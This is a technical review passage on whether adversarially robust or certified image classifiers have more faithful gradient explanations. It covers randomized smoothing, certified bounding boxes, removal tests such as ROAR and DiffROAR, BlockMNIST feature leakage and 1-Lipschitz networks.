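The decision boundary is the line 5 × x1 + 6 × x2 = 1.1, which is 0.14 from the black picture (0, 0). Both pixels matter almost equally at the boundary, and the largest box reflects this with widths of 0.11 and 0.092. At the black picture itself, the ReLU is off, so only x2 affects the margin. Extrapolating from the gradient there puts the boundary at x2 = 0.6, but no valid picture lies on that boundary, because the ReLU is on whenever x2 is 0.6.

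Wang and colleagues then give a condition under which the gradient is a good substitute for the normal vector. Suppose that within some distance of the picture, the gradient never changes by more than lambda times the distance moved, and that the nearest boundary point lies within that range. The gradient at the picture then differs from the normal by at most lambda times the distance to the boundary (Proposition 1). This follows directly from the limit on how fast the gradient changes, because they define the normal as the gradient at the boundary point.

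Robust networks have boundaries that are farther away, so the proposition does not by itself favour them. In the ImageNet tests, the average distance was 0.55 for the standard network and 2.62 for one adversarially trained with Euclidean attacks, so lambda has to fall by more than a factor of about 4.8 for the limit to improve. The researchers cite earlier work linking stable predictions to stable gradients, but Proposition 1 assumes this stability.

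Their Theorem 1 bounds the difference, under randomized smoothing, between the gradient at the picture and at the nearest adversarial example. The bound shrinks as the noise increases, but they prove it only for a single-layer network with output ReLU(w · x). The smoothed gradient of such a network always points along w and varies only in length, so the theorem cannot show that smoothing turns a gradient towards the normal. For deep networks, where the direction can change, the evidence is experimental. On 500 pictures and a ResNet-50, the difference between smoothed gradients at the picture and at the boundary fell as the noise increased.

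### Distances measured on ImageNet

The main experiment compares the gradient at each of 1,500 ImageNet pictures with the gradient at the nearest boundary point that a combination of attacks found. The table shows the results for four ResNet-50 networks, one standard and three adversarially trained.

| | Standard | Euclidean attack, up to 3.0 | Per-pixel attack, up to 4/255 | Per-pixel attack, up to 8/255 |
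|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two gradients | 8.48 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
| Average distance to the boundary | 0.548 | 2.617 | 2.058 | 1.949 |
| Pictures with a boundary point found | 72.1% | 74.1% | 98.9% | 99.1% |

The difference falls about twentyfold for the network trained with Euclidean attacks. But Wang and colleagues do not mention scaling the gradients to a common length, and they cannot have scaled them to length 1, because some of the reported differences exceed 2, the maximum for two vectors of that length. Shrinking all gradients would therefore reduce the difference even if their directions stayed the same, and adversarial training does shrink gradients. Two perpendicular gradients of length 0.29 differ by 0.41, so even the lowest value in the table could occur without any alignment. The angle between the two gradients would have measured their alignment regardless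 of length.

The boundary search is another weakness. For more than a quarter of the pictures, it found no adversarial example for the standard network or the one trained with Euclidean attacks. In those cases, the program returned the last point of its first attack, which is not on the boundary.

### Attributions inside the object's box

Wang and colleagues also measured whether the explanations concentrate on the object, using rectangles that people had drawn around it. One score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the rectangle. Another, called Loc., measures how well the set of positive pixels overlaps with the rectangle, regardless of the size of their attributions.

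They tested existing methods and two new ones. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient at the nearest boundary point. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) averages the gradient along the line from that point to the picture, then multiplies the average, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the picture and the boundary point. The table compares the standard network with the one trained with Euclidean attacks.

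| Explanation | Share in rectangle, standard | Share in rectangle, adversarial | Loc., standard | Loc., adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| BSM | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| BIG | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

For plain gradients, adversarial training raises the share inside the rectangle from 0.47 to 0.60 but leaves Loc. at 0.33. If the rectangles cover about half of each picture on average, attributions with random sizes and signs would have an expected share of about 0.5 and a Loc. of about 0.33, which is roughly how the standard network's gradients score. Adversarial training concentrates the large gradients on the object but does not make their signs more informative about its location.

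The BSM row is a problem for the proposed explanation. For standard networks, the gradient at the nearest boundary scores exactly the same as the gradient at the input. It should be clearer if the input gradient is noisy because it misses that boundary. Wang and colleagues infer that an explanation has to combine several pieces of the boundary. But the BSM score also rises from 0.47 to 0.60 with adversarial training, which suggests that the training changes the boundary itself, in addition to any change in how well the gradient reflects it.

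Explanations can also become clearer without robust training. On the standard network, BIG and the average over noisy copies each improve on the plain gradient's share by about half as much as adversarial training does. But some of BIG's advantage may come from its formula. For a linear classifier, BIG gives each pixel a score proportional to the square of its weight. Squaring makes all scores positive and emphasises the largest ones, which can improve the measures without revealing anything new about the classifier.

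The rectangles only measure agreement with what people consider relevant, which is a form of legibility. One example in the paper also tests faithfulness. The network predicted "Labrador retriever" for a photograph of a black dog and a white dog. An existing method marked both dogs, while BIG mainly marked the black one. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to "English foxhound", but removing the white dog did not change it. BIG marked the right dog, but one photograph is little evidence for the method as a whole.

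### Directions that leave the set of natural pictures

Realistic pictures form a thin subset, called the data manifold, of all possible pixel patterns. Some small changes to a realistic picture produce another realistic picture, while others leave the manifold and add something like static. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes the clear gradients of robust networks to their low sensitivity to changes that leave the manifold.

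They split the gradient g into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, g_off. If one adds a little random noise of variance s² in every direction, the expected squared change in the output is about s² × ‖g‖². The noise perpendicular to the manifold contributes s² × ‖g_off‖² of this. The perpendicular share of the sensitivity is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²,

which is also the share of the squared gradient that points away from realistic pictures. If the part along the manifold has length 3 and the perpendicular part has length 1, both shares are 1/10. For small noise, being robust off the manifold and having a gradient that lies along it are thus the same property.

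This equivalence does not explain why robust training, which usually penalises sensitivity in all directions alike, would produce the property. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the training pictures apart. Sensitivity in other directions does not improve accuracy on those pictures, so a penalty can remove it without reducing that accuracy. They have not proved this rigorously for deep networks.

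Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the argument. They trained ResNet-18 networks with a gradient-length penalty, random noise or Euclidean PGD attacks, each at several strengths. Weakly regularised networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As regularisation increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed nearly constant. At still greater strengths, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

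The clarity of the gradients followed the same pattern. Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to change a picture to make it more typical of its class. As robustness increased, the similarity rose to a peak and then declined. They call the networks beyond the peak excessively robust. Banerjee and colleagues saw something similar in certifiably trained networks, whose maps lost parts of the object, although Srinivas and colleagues did not test training with interval bounds.

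The comparison with a diffusion model mainly measures legibility. The background is part of what makes a picture typical of its class, even if it doesn't help to distinguish the classes. In their theory, Srinivas and colleagues divide a picture into the signal, which helps to distinguish the classes, and the distractor, which is everything else. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely within the signal. But a network whose gradient also covered the distractor could match the diffusion model better than that classifier would.

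Another of their experiments directly measured what the network depends on. They added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor and applied noise to either the digit or the letter. The standard network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network. This supports the claim that robust networks rely on more sensible features, at least where a distractor is unrelated to the answer.

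The account also implies that the noisy gradients of standard networks are correct, because these networks react to changes that never occur in ordinary pictures.

Recent work supports the account only in part. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies attacks that reconstruct private training data from a classifier, finds that robust models concentrate more of their gradients on meaningful directions. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on this property of adversarially trained networks to construct realistic changes that would alter a decision. But *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds that even in the most robust models, the dominant directions of the "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs the model accepts as examples of a class, overlap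 with the main directions of natural images only slightly more than chance. The two findings are compatible if robust training improves the gradients near real pictures but has much less effect on the strange inputs that a network also accepts.

### Smoothed networks with a certificate

Adversarially trained networks usually come without a guarantee, so their gradients are only indirect evidence about certified robustness. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied smoothed classifiers, which do have one. If sigma is the standard deviation of the noise, p1 the smoothed score of the predicted class and p2 that of the closest rival, the decision cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

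(sigma / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With sigma = 0.5, p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.73. The proof rests on the fact that moving the picture by a distance d can change Φ⁻¹ of any smoothed score by at most d/sigma. The leading score can fall by this amount while the rival's rises by it, so the gap closes at half the distance that one change alone would need.

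Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 that had been trained on noisy ImageNet pictures without adversarial training. They then adjusted pictures over 300 gradient steps to raise the network's score for a chosen class. The pictures came to resemble that class, whereas a standard network produced only a grainy version of the original. More noise made the objects more coherent but lowered accuracy. The pictures still had flaws, such as several overlapping dishes in one picture of a solar dish, and the researchers again judged the results by eye.

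This shows that clear gradients don't require adversarial training, but not that a certificate produces them. The proof holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, including one that depends on a meaningless pattern of pixels. Smoothing limits how fast the score can change, but not which pixels change it. The certified region is also a ball, which allows the same maximum change to every pixel, so it can't be used to rank them.

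The certificate applies to the average of the class probabilities, but the researchers made the pictures from the average of the raw scores, which gave more convincing results. The pictures therefore do not come directly from the certified classifier.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the link in the other direction. They trained networks directly to have gradients that people find meaningful and found that these networks resisted attacks significantly better. The link therefore seems to work both ways. However, Etmann and colleagues had warned that a penalty meant to improve alignment may also shrink the gradient, which by itself makes a network more robust.

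### Changing the gradient but not the classifier

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection. Most classifiers turn their scores f_1, f_2, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + …).

Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities, decisions and losses stay the same, but the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of g.

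We can use this to produce an explanation that is easy to read but false. Let g be a weighted sum of the pixels whose weights form a picture of a cat. If we add g to every class score and the weights are large enough, the gradient of each score looks like a cat, even when the network correctly classifies a photograph of a lorry.

The objection affects the earlier studies differently, because they took gradients of different quantities.

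| Study | Gradient of | Can adding g change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | the loss | no |
| Etmann and colleagues, alignment | the predicted class's score | yes |
| Etmann and colleagues, two-class version | the lead over the closest rival | no |
| Wang and colleagues | the predicted class's score | yes |
| Kaur and colleagues | the target class's score | yes |
| Srinivas and colleagues, theory | class probabilities | no |

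The problem also affects the normal vectors that Wang and colleagues use. The normal of the boundary between two classes is the gradient of the difference between their scores. Wang and colleagues instead use the gradient of one class score at the boundary, and adding g can change that gradient without moving the boundary.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues that the gradients of robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation, because the attack used in adversarial training depends on them. This argument does not hold for the change just described. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which adding g does not change, so the attack finds the same adversarial examples and the training loss stays the same. Adversarial training therefore does not penalize such a term.

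Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that an ordinary network's class score partly describes how typical a picture is of its class, as an image generator would, and that this makes the score's gradient look structured. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training one network to strengthen this description and another to weaken it. The first had clearer gradients than an ordinary network, and the second had noisier ones. A network trained with a penalty on the gradient's length also had clear gradients.

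They then used the gradients to choose the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the picture's average colour and measured how much accuracy fell. In one version of the test, they altered the pictures according to each network's gradients but always measured the accuracy of the same ordinary network. Gradients from the network with the strengthened description and from the one with the penalty identified irrelevant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did.

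This result makes such tests harder to use as evidence of faithfulness. A gradient computed from another network contains no information about what is particular to the ordinary one. It can still do well on the test because both networks rely on the object, so a method that finds the object will do well for almost any accurate network. The clear gradients were useful here, but they were not faithful in the sense of showing what is specific to the network being tested.

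### Certified boxes and score differences

A network's decision depends only on the differences between its scores, so adding g to all of them changes neither the true safe region around a picture nor the largest box that an exact verifier could find. In this respect, the bounding map is a better explanation than the gradient of a class score.

Approximate verifiers may lose this advantage, depending on how they compute the lead. Liu and colleagues bound the two scores separately before subtracting. Suppose that two features are both 0 and the scores are

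f1 = 1 + x1 + x2 and f2 = −x1 − x2.

The margin is 1 + 2 × x1 + 2 × x2, and the largest box gives both features a width of 0.25. If we add 3 × x1 to both scores, the margin stays the same. But with separate bounds, the certified lead becomes

1 − 6 × epsilon_1 − 2 × epsilon_2,

and the widths become 0.083 and 0.25. The first feature now looks three times as sensitive as the second, although the classifier treats them alike. A verifier can avoid this error by subtracting one score from the other before it computes any bounds, so that the added term cancels.

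Srinivas and Fleuret describe another manipulation, which also affects the gradient of the loss. They add a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss. A ripple 0.001 high changes the loss by at most 0.001, but it can change the gradient by any amount if it is steep enough. Adversarial training does not rule this out either, because the ripple also changes the worst loss in the region by at most 0.001.

Such a ripple hardly changes the true safe region. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1.2 at the picture. If we add a ripple of the same height to the margin, shrinking all the widths of the original box by 0.1% is enough to guarantee that the box is safe again. Because the box depends on how far the margin can fall over a whole region, meaningless variations in slope have little effect on a tightly computed bounding map, in both standard and robust networks.

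## Tests with planted or removed features

Most of the evidence about gradients so far concerns how they look or how well they match the object in a picture, which cannot show whether they are faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers need to know which features matter. They can remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much worse the network performs, or they can build a task in which only one part of each picture indicates the answer. Adversarially trained networks did clearly better than standard ones in both kinds of test. But the researchers tested gradients and other attributions, not bounding maps, and a small example suggests that the result may not apply to bounding maps.

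### Removing pixels and training again

The simplest removal test blanks out the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. But the network wasn't trained on pictures with blank patches, so its accuracy may fall just because they are unfamiliar. As Sarpong and Commey explain, ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with this by training a fresh network on the blanked pictures. If accuracy falls much further than it does after removing random pixels, the highest-ranked pixels carry information. KAR (keep and retrain) instead keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, so a good ranking should leave accuracy high.

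Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, applied both tests to adversarial training. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks of many strengths and ranked the pixels by the gradient of the loss. They then blanked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained three new networks for each percentage. Their score is the area between the accuracy curve and the curve for a random ranking.

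The scores rose with the strength of the attack used in training, except for the KAR score of the plain gradient in networks trained with Euclidean attacks. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell as the scores rose, which Kim and colleagues describe as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But accuracy and the scores both depend on the strength of the attack, so the result doesn't show that a network must become less accurate for its gradients to become more faithful.

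### DiffROAR

ROAR looks only at the top of a ranking. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, wanted to know whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones, so they compared the two ends directly:

DiffROAR = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%.

Each accuracy comes from a new network of the same design, trained and tested on pictures with all other pixels set to zero. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the low-ranked pixels carry more information than the high-ranked ones.

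To see how the score works, suppose each picture has four pixels, each with the value 1 or −1, and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Pixel 1 always matches the class, pixel 2 matches it 80% of the time, and pixels 3 and 4 are random. Map A ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4, and map B ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1.

| Pixels kept | Map A, top | Map A, bottom | Score | Map B, top | Map B, bottom | Score |
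|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | +50 | 80% | 100% | −20 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | +50 | 80% | 100% | −20 |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | +20 | 80% | 100% | −20 |

Shah and colleagues computed the score on four real-image datasets and averaged it over five runs. For standard networks, the results ranged from modest to very poor. Fully connected networks scored above zero on SVHN, but no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST at most values of k. ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below zero whenever k was under about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients carried less information about the class than those with the smallest.

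The adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four datasets. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, they beat the standard networks by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. Their scores rose with the strength of the attack used in training. The gap also appeared in other network designs. With 20% of the pixels kept, three standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while networks trained with per-pixel attacks of up to 6/255 scored around 15.

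Shah and colleagues varied the retraining settings and replaced the missing pixels with random noise instead of zeros, and the pattern stayed the same. When they skipped retraining, the ResNets still differed in the expected way, but the result changed for fully connected networks, with both the standard and the adversarially trained ones passing.

### A digit beside an uninformative block

With real pictures, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network should use. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, in which each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten "0" or "1", which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same square pattern of lines and gives no information about the class. The digit appears at the top or the bottom at random.

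Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test pictures correctly, and their decisions almost never changed when the researchers blanked the null block. A map that explains the decision should therefore mark the digit, not the null block. The gradients of adversarially trained networks marked the digit, while those of standard networks marked both blocks. The result was the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

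To find out why, Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every picture and trained new standard networks. The gradients of these networks marked only the digit. The researchers conclude that the original networks showed feature leakage, in which the gradient for one picture also marks places where the evidence appears in other pictures.

They also tested whether noisy gradients are left over from the random initial weights. On four datasets of real images, the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times as large. Leftover randomness is therefore an unlikely cause of noisy gradients in general. It could still matter for the few pixels that are black in every training image, since they would have little effect on a comparison over all pixels.

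### The theorem behind leakage

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simpler version of the task. In its smallest form, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. Earlier work shows that if training an extremely wide network with one hidden layer converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes its smallest margin over the data as large as possible. They prove that at least one such classifier has a gradient that is the same size at all five possible signal positions and zero at the other five.

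On these inputs, the classifier in the proof adds the first five numbers and checks the sign of the total. This is always correct because four of the five are zero. Its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for every input, so it cannot show which of the five positions holds the signal in a given input.

Yet the gradient describes this classifier perfectly, because a change at any of the five positions would alter the total equally. Gradients may also be accurate for BlockMNIST, where blanking the null block doesn't change the decision but drawing a digit there might. Shah and colleagues accept that the standard gradients reflect such hypothetical changes. They object that people use attributions to find what mattered in a particular image, and would wrongly conclude that the square pattern had influenced the decision. Whether the gradient fails therefore depends partly on what someone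 uses it to find out.

For adversarial training, they have only a conjecture about the max-margin classifier for attacks of nearly 0.5 per number. They propose that it ignores any number between −1/3 and 1/3 and responds to numbers outside that range with 3 × size − 1, keeping the sign. The gradient of this classifier is zero everywhere except at the signal, so nothing leaks. The conjecture cannot be right for inputs of ten numbers, because moving each number by slightly more than 0.4 already changes the classifier's decision. Their experiment is better evidence. In it, the gradient of a network trained on these inputs against attacks of up to 0.35 clearly singled out the signal.

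### Leakage in certified boxes

Shah and colleagues did not compute certified boxes, but we can do so for both classifiers. If an input has +1 in the first position, the decision of the classifier that adds is safe as long as the widths of the first five numbers sum to less than 1. The largest box gives each of these five a width of 0.2 and leaves the other five numbers unlimited, so the bounding map leaks in the same way as the gradient.

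For the classifier that ignores small numbers, the margin is the sum of five responses. The largest box gives each of the first five numbers a width of 0.4. At the worst corner, the signal falls to 0.6 and contributes 0.8, while the other four numbers fall to −0.4 and contribute −0.2 each, so the margin is zero. The widths are equal because, once a number has left the ignored range, each extra unit of width lowers the margin by the same amount for every number.

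The two bounding maps are therefore identical apart from their scale, although the gradients differ completely. In this example, robust training removes the leakage from the gradient but not from the box, which covers changes large enough to create a false signal at one of the empty positions. Such a signal does as much harm as weakening the real one. A bounding map can be better than a gradient for detecting such changes, as the earlier hidden-ReLU example showed. But the good scores of robust gradients don't guarantee that robust bounding maps would do well at locating the evidence in a particular picture.

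### Sparse maps

The gradients of adversarially trained networks also tend to be sparse, with a few large values and many close to zero. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) explain this for single-layer networks in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. A feature's strength here means its average agreement with the correct answer. If the attack can move each feature by up to epsilon, a training step shrinks, on average, the weights of features whose strength is below epsilon. For example, if epsilon is 0.1, training pushes the weight of a feature with strength 0.05 towards zero, even though the feature carries some information. The exact theorem concerns weighted averages over groups of features that are independent of the rest once the class is known.

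The measure of sparsity for deeper networks was the Gini index, which is 0 when all attributions are the same size and close to 1 when one feature has nearly all of the attribution. The attributions came from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from a reference picture to the actual one. The table compares adversarial training with an L1 penalty, a common way to make models sparse by adding the sizes of the weights to the loss. All figures are changes relative to a standard network.

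| Data | Gini, adversarial | Accuracy lost (points) | Gini, L1 penalty | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.06 | 0.8 | +0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.06 | 4.7 | +0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.081 | 0.57 | +0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom (table of features) | +0.06 | 2.5 | +0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (table of features) | +0.17 | 0.9 | +0.15 | 0.1 |

For images, then, adversarial training made attributions much sparser than the penalty did, sometimes at little cost in accuracy.

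A sparse map is quicker to read, but its Gini index does not depend on whether the map marks the right pixels. A map of a handwritten digit that marks only one arbitrary corner pixel has an index of 0.999. Sparsity can even be a fault if the network uses many features, like the classifier in the model by Tsipras and colleagues, which averages 1,600 weak features.

Sparsity also doesn't seem to be why robust gradients pass the removal tests. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* reports that only training with per-pixel attacks made gradients sparser. Yet the gradients of networks trained with Euclidean attacks did well on DiffROAR and highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, these gradients were slightly better than the others at identifying the most important pixels, while those of networks trained with per-pixel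 attacks were better at identifying the unimportant ones.

### Attribution methods other than gradients

If robust networks rely on more sensible features, other kinds of explanation should show this too. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, tested nine attribution methods on 12 ImageNet networks. The networks included standard and adversarially trained versions of five designs. Three of the methods use input gradients. Two, CAM and GradCAM, combine the outputs of the last convolutional layer into a coarse heatmap. The other four cover or blur parts of the picture and record how the score changes.

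With the gradient-based methods, the adversarially trained networks' maps located the labelled object significantly better than the standard networks' maps did. With the other two groups of methods, the difference was not significant. CAM heatmaps of the two kinds of network mostly looked alike. At this coarse scale, both kinds seem to rely on the same parts of a photograph, and the adversarially trained networks' advantage seems to lie mainly in how well the gradient reveals those parts. This weakens the third part of the 2019 claim, that robust networks themselves use more sensible features, but doesn't refute it, because a coarse heatmap cannot show differences in fine texture.

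BlockMNIST gave a different result. Shah and colleagues tried five further attribution methods on it, including occlusion, which covers small patches and records the change in the score. All five marked the null block in standard networks. In adversarially trained networks, only one method marked it, and only on one network design. Occlusion does not use gradients, so the standard networks' scores must have changed when parts of the null block were covered, even though their decisions almost never did. The noisy gradients therefore reflected a real difference between the standard and adversarially trained networks.

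Nourelahi and colleagues also used two removal tests without retraining. Deletion blanks pixels in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the area under the network's confidence curve, where a smaller area is better. Insertion adds the pixels to a blank picture in the same order, and a larger area is better. Adversarially trained networks always had the best deletion scores, and standard networks always had the best insertion scores.

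Both results mostly reflect the networks' confidence. The standard ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89 and the adversarially trained one 0.56. If confidence fell to zero in a straight line for both, the areas under the deletion curves would be 0.445 and 0.28, and the adversarially trained network would get the better score even if the two maps were equally good. Across networks, the correlation between average confidence and deletion score was 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using these tests to compare networks whose confidence differs.

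In the same experiments, adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.15% to 56.25% and the DenseNet-161's from 77.14% to 66.12%. A network trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures reached 77.31%, and its maps located objects better than the standard network's, though not as well as the fully adversarially trained network's. Maps can therefore improve without a loss of accuracy, at least by this measure.

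### What a removal score measures

Retraining on the altered pictures makes a removal test less sensitive to how unusual they look, but it also changes what the test measures. The new network learns from whatever information remains and may use pixels that the original ignored, so the score depends on both the data and the original network. Shah and colleagues say the main limitation of both ROAR and DiffROAR is the assumption that the new network learns the same features as the original.

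Map B in the invented example shows that a correct map can score badly. It would be exactly right for a network that relies mainly on pixel 2, gives small random weights to pixels 3 and 4, and ignores pixel 1. It still scores −20, while map A, which would be wrong for that network, scores up to +50.

The same thing happens in the model by Tsipras and colleagues, where the strong feature ranks last for the classifier that averages the 1,600 weak ones. A new classifier given only the top 5% of features has 80 weak ones and is right about 81% of the time. One given only the bottom 5% has the strong feature and is right at least 95% of the time. The DiffROAR score is therefore −14 or lower, even though the gradient describes the averaging classifier perfectly. Standard ResNets may likewise have negative scores because they use scattered, individually weak features, not because their gradients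 are inaccurate.

The good scores of adversarially trained networks show that the pixels with large gradients carry useful information about the class, not just that the gradient maps look tidy. The claim that the networks use these pixels goes further, and BlockMNIST supports it better because the researchers there checked the networks' decisions directly.

Redundant features cause another problem. Shah and colleagues describe data in which every feature is negative for one class and positive for the other. Any single feature then identifies the class, so every ranking scores zero, including a correct ranking for a network that uses only one feature.

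The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class to the new network. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that ROAR can leave pixels with negative attributions in place. If these lie on the object, they reveal it to the new network even after ROAR removes 90% of the features. The paper adds that ROAR's results contradict theoretical predictions. Shah and colleagues' version of DiffROAR avoids the problem with negative attributions because it ranks pixels by the size of the gradient. But if a map traces an object, keeping only the lowest-ranked pixels leaves an object-shaped hole, which a new network could learn to recognise. This would raise the accuracy for the bottom pixels and make a clear map look worse than it is.

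A score can also reflect a weakness of the network instead of the attribution method. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a good and a poor network on each of three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. They ranked attribution methods by how little their maps change between similar images, and on CIFAR-10 integrated gradients came last for the good network but fourth for the poor one. They also examined the smallest change to the top-ranked pixels that alters the decision. This measure depends heavily on how robust the network is, so using it to compare standard and adversarially trained networks would be misleading. Attacks on the narrowest intervals of a bounding map are likewise informative only within a single network.

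Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing explanations only between pictures to which the network gives similar scores. Their measure ranked explanation methods in the same order for good and poor networks. But it measures only stability, and in their tests the second most stable method had the lowest fidelity. Adversarial training does not guarantee this kind of stability. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that this training makes maps sparser and steadier under small changes to the input, but that they can still change noticeably when the prediction stays the same.

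No test has replaced ROAR. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness, but it takes so much computation that researchers have used it only at small scale, and Nourelahi and colleagues left it out of their study for that reason. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies it to tables of personal data, such as records of credit card customers, where retraining is quick, and adds a benchmark with controlled data. Its version of ROAR averages the attributions over all the training examples and removes the same features from every example, so it tests a description of the whole model rather than the explanation of any single decision.

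### Applying DiffROAR to bounding maps

DiffROAR needs only a ranking of the pixels, so it could also test bounding maps. One would compute the largest certified box for every training and test picture, rank the pixels from the narrowest interval to the widest, and keep only the top or bottom k%. One would then train new networks on each version and compare their accuracies. With ten values of k, two versions for each value and five runs per version, this would take 100 training runs for each network tested.

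Computing the boxes could take much longer. Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 pictures, and at MaRVeL's average of 34 minutes per picture, the boxes for a single network would take about four and a half years on one machine. The faster methods of Liu and colleagues or of Li and colleagues are more realistic, but their looser proofs can change the ranking, so a low score might be due to the verifier.

The choice of comparisons would matter more than usual. A random ranking is too easy to beat, because many pixels at the edge of a digit picture are always black, and any map that ranks the middle first would do well. Three other rankings would be more informative:

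- The size of the margin's gradient. Any difference in score would show what the box adds in a deeper network.
- The network's average bounding map, used for every picture. In fully connected MNIST networks, the individual maps are so alike that they would probably score no better than this average.
- The bounding map of another picture of the same class. If it scores as well as the picture's own map, the map says little about the individual decision.

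BlockMNIST would be a useful second test. The score would be the share of the narrowest intervals that fall in the null block. The calculation with ten numbers suggests that this share could stay high even for adversarially trained networks. If it did, one could draw a faint digit in the null block and check whether the decision changes. That would show whether the narrow intervals there reflect a real weakness in the network or only a loose proof.

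## Comparison with object outlines and human attention

Ordinary photographs have no planted evidence like BlockMNIST's, so researchers often compare explanations with human judgement, using either the outline of the labelled object or the regions that people mark as important. Robust networks do well in these comparisons. But experiments with altered photographs show that adversarially trained networks can depend more on the background than standard networks do, even when their explanation maps cover the object.

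### Networks with a built-in certificate

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers with this property in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. For two classes, such a network has a single output f(x), whose sign gives the decision and whose size is the margin. If f(x) is 0.8, every picture within a Euclidean distance of 0.8 of x gets the same decision, so the margin is a certified radius. Computing it takes a single run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, whereas a verifier has to bound every layer again for each picture.

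Making every layer 1-Lipschitz is enough to build such a network. Serrurier and colleagues keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal, so that they don't stretch distances, and replace the ReLU with a function that sorts pairs of values.

Like the radius certified for a smoothed classifier, this radius does not rank features, so any ranking has to come from the gradient. Even the largest box inside the certified ball has the same width for every pixel (0.8/√n in the example, or about 0.029 for a digit with 784 pixels).

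The training loss gives this gradient a special meaning. One part of the loss rewards a large difference between the average outputs for the two classes, and another penalises outputs that are on the wrong side of zero or too close to it. Minimising the loss is equivalent to an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move the pictures of one class onto those of the other. The solution pairs each picture x with a picture z of the other class, and the output changes between them by exactly their distance. Since it can't change any faster, it must change at the maximum rate all along the straight line from x to z. The gradient at x therefore has length 1 and lies along that line. If f(x) is 0.8, moving 0.8 against the gradient brings the output to zero, and the certificate rules out any closer boundary point. The nearest adversarial example is thus

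x − f(x) × (gradient of f at x).

Serrurier and colleagues prove this only for a perfect solution and two classes that do not overlap. A trained network approximates that solution. Their first ImageNet network, which has 1,000 classes, misclassifies about a third of the pictures.

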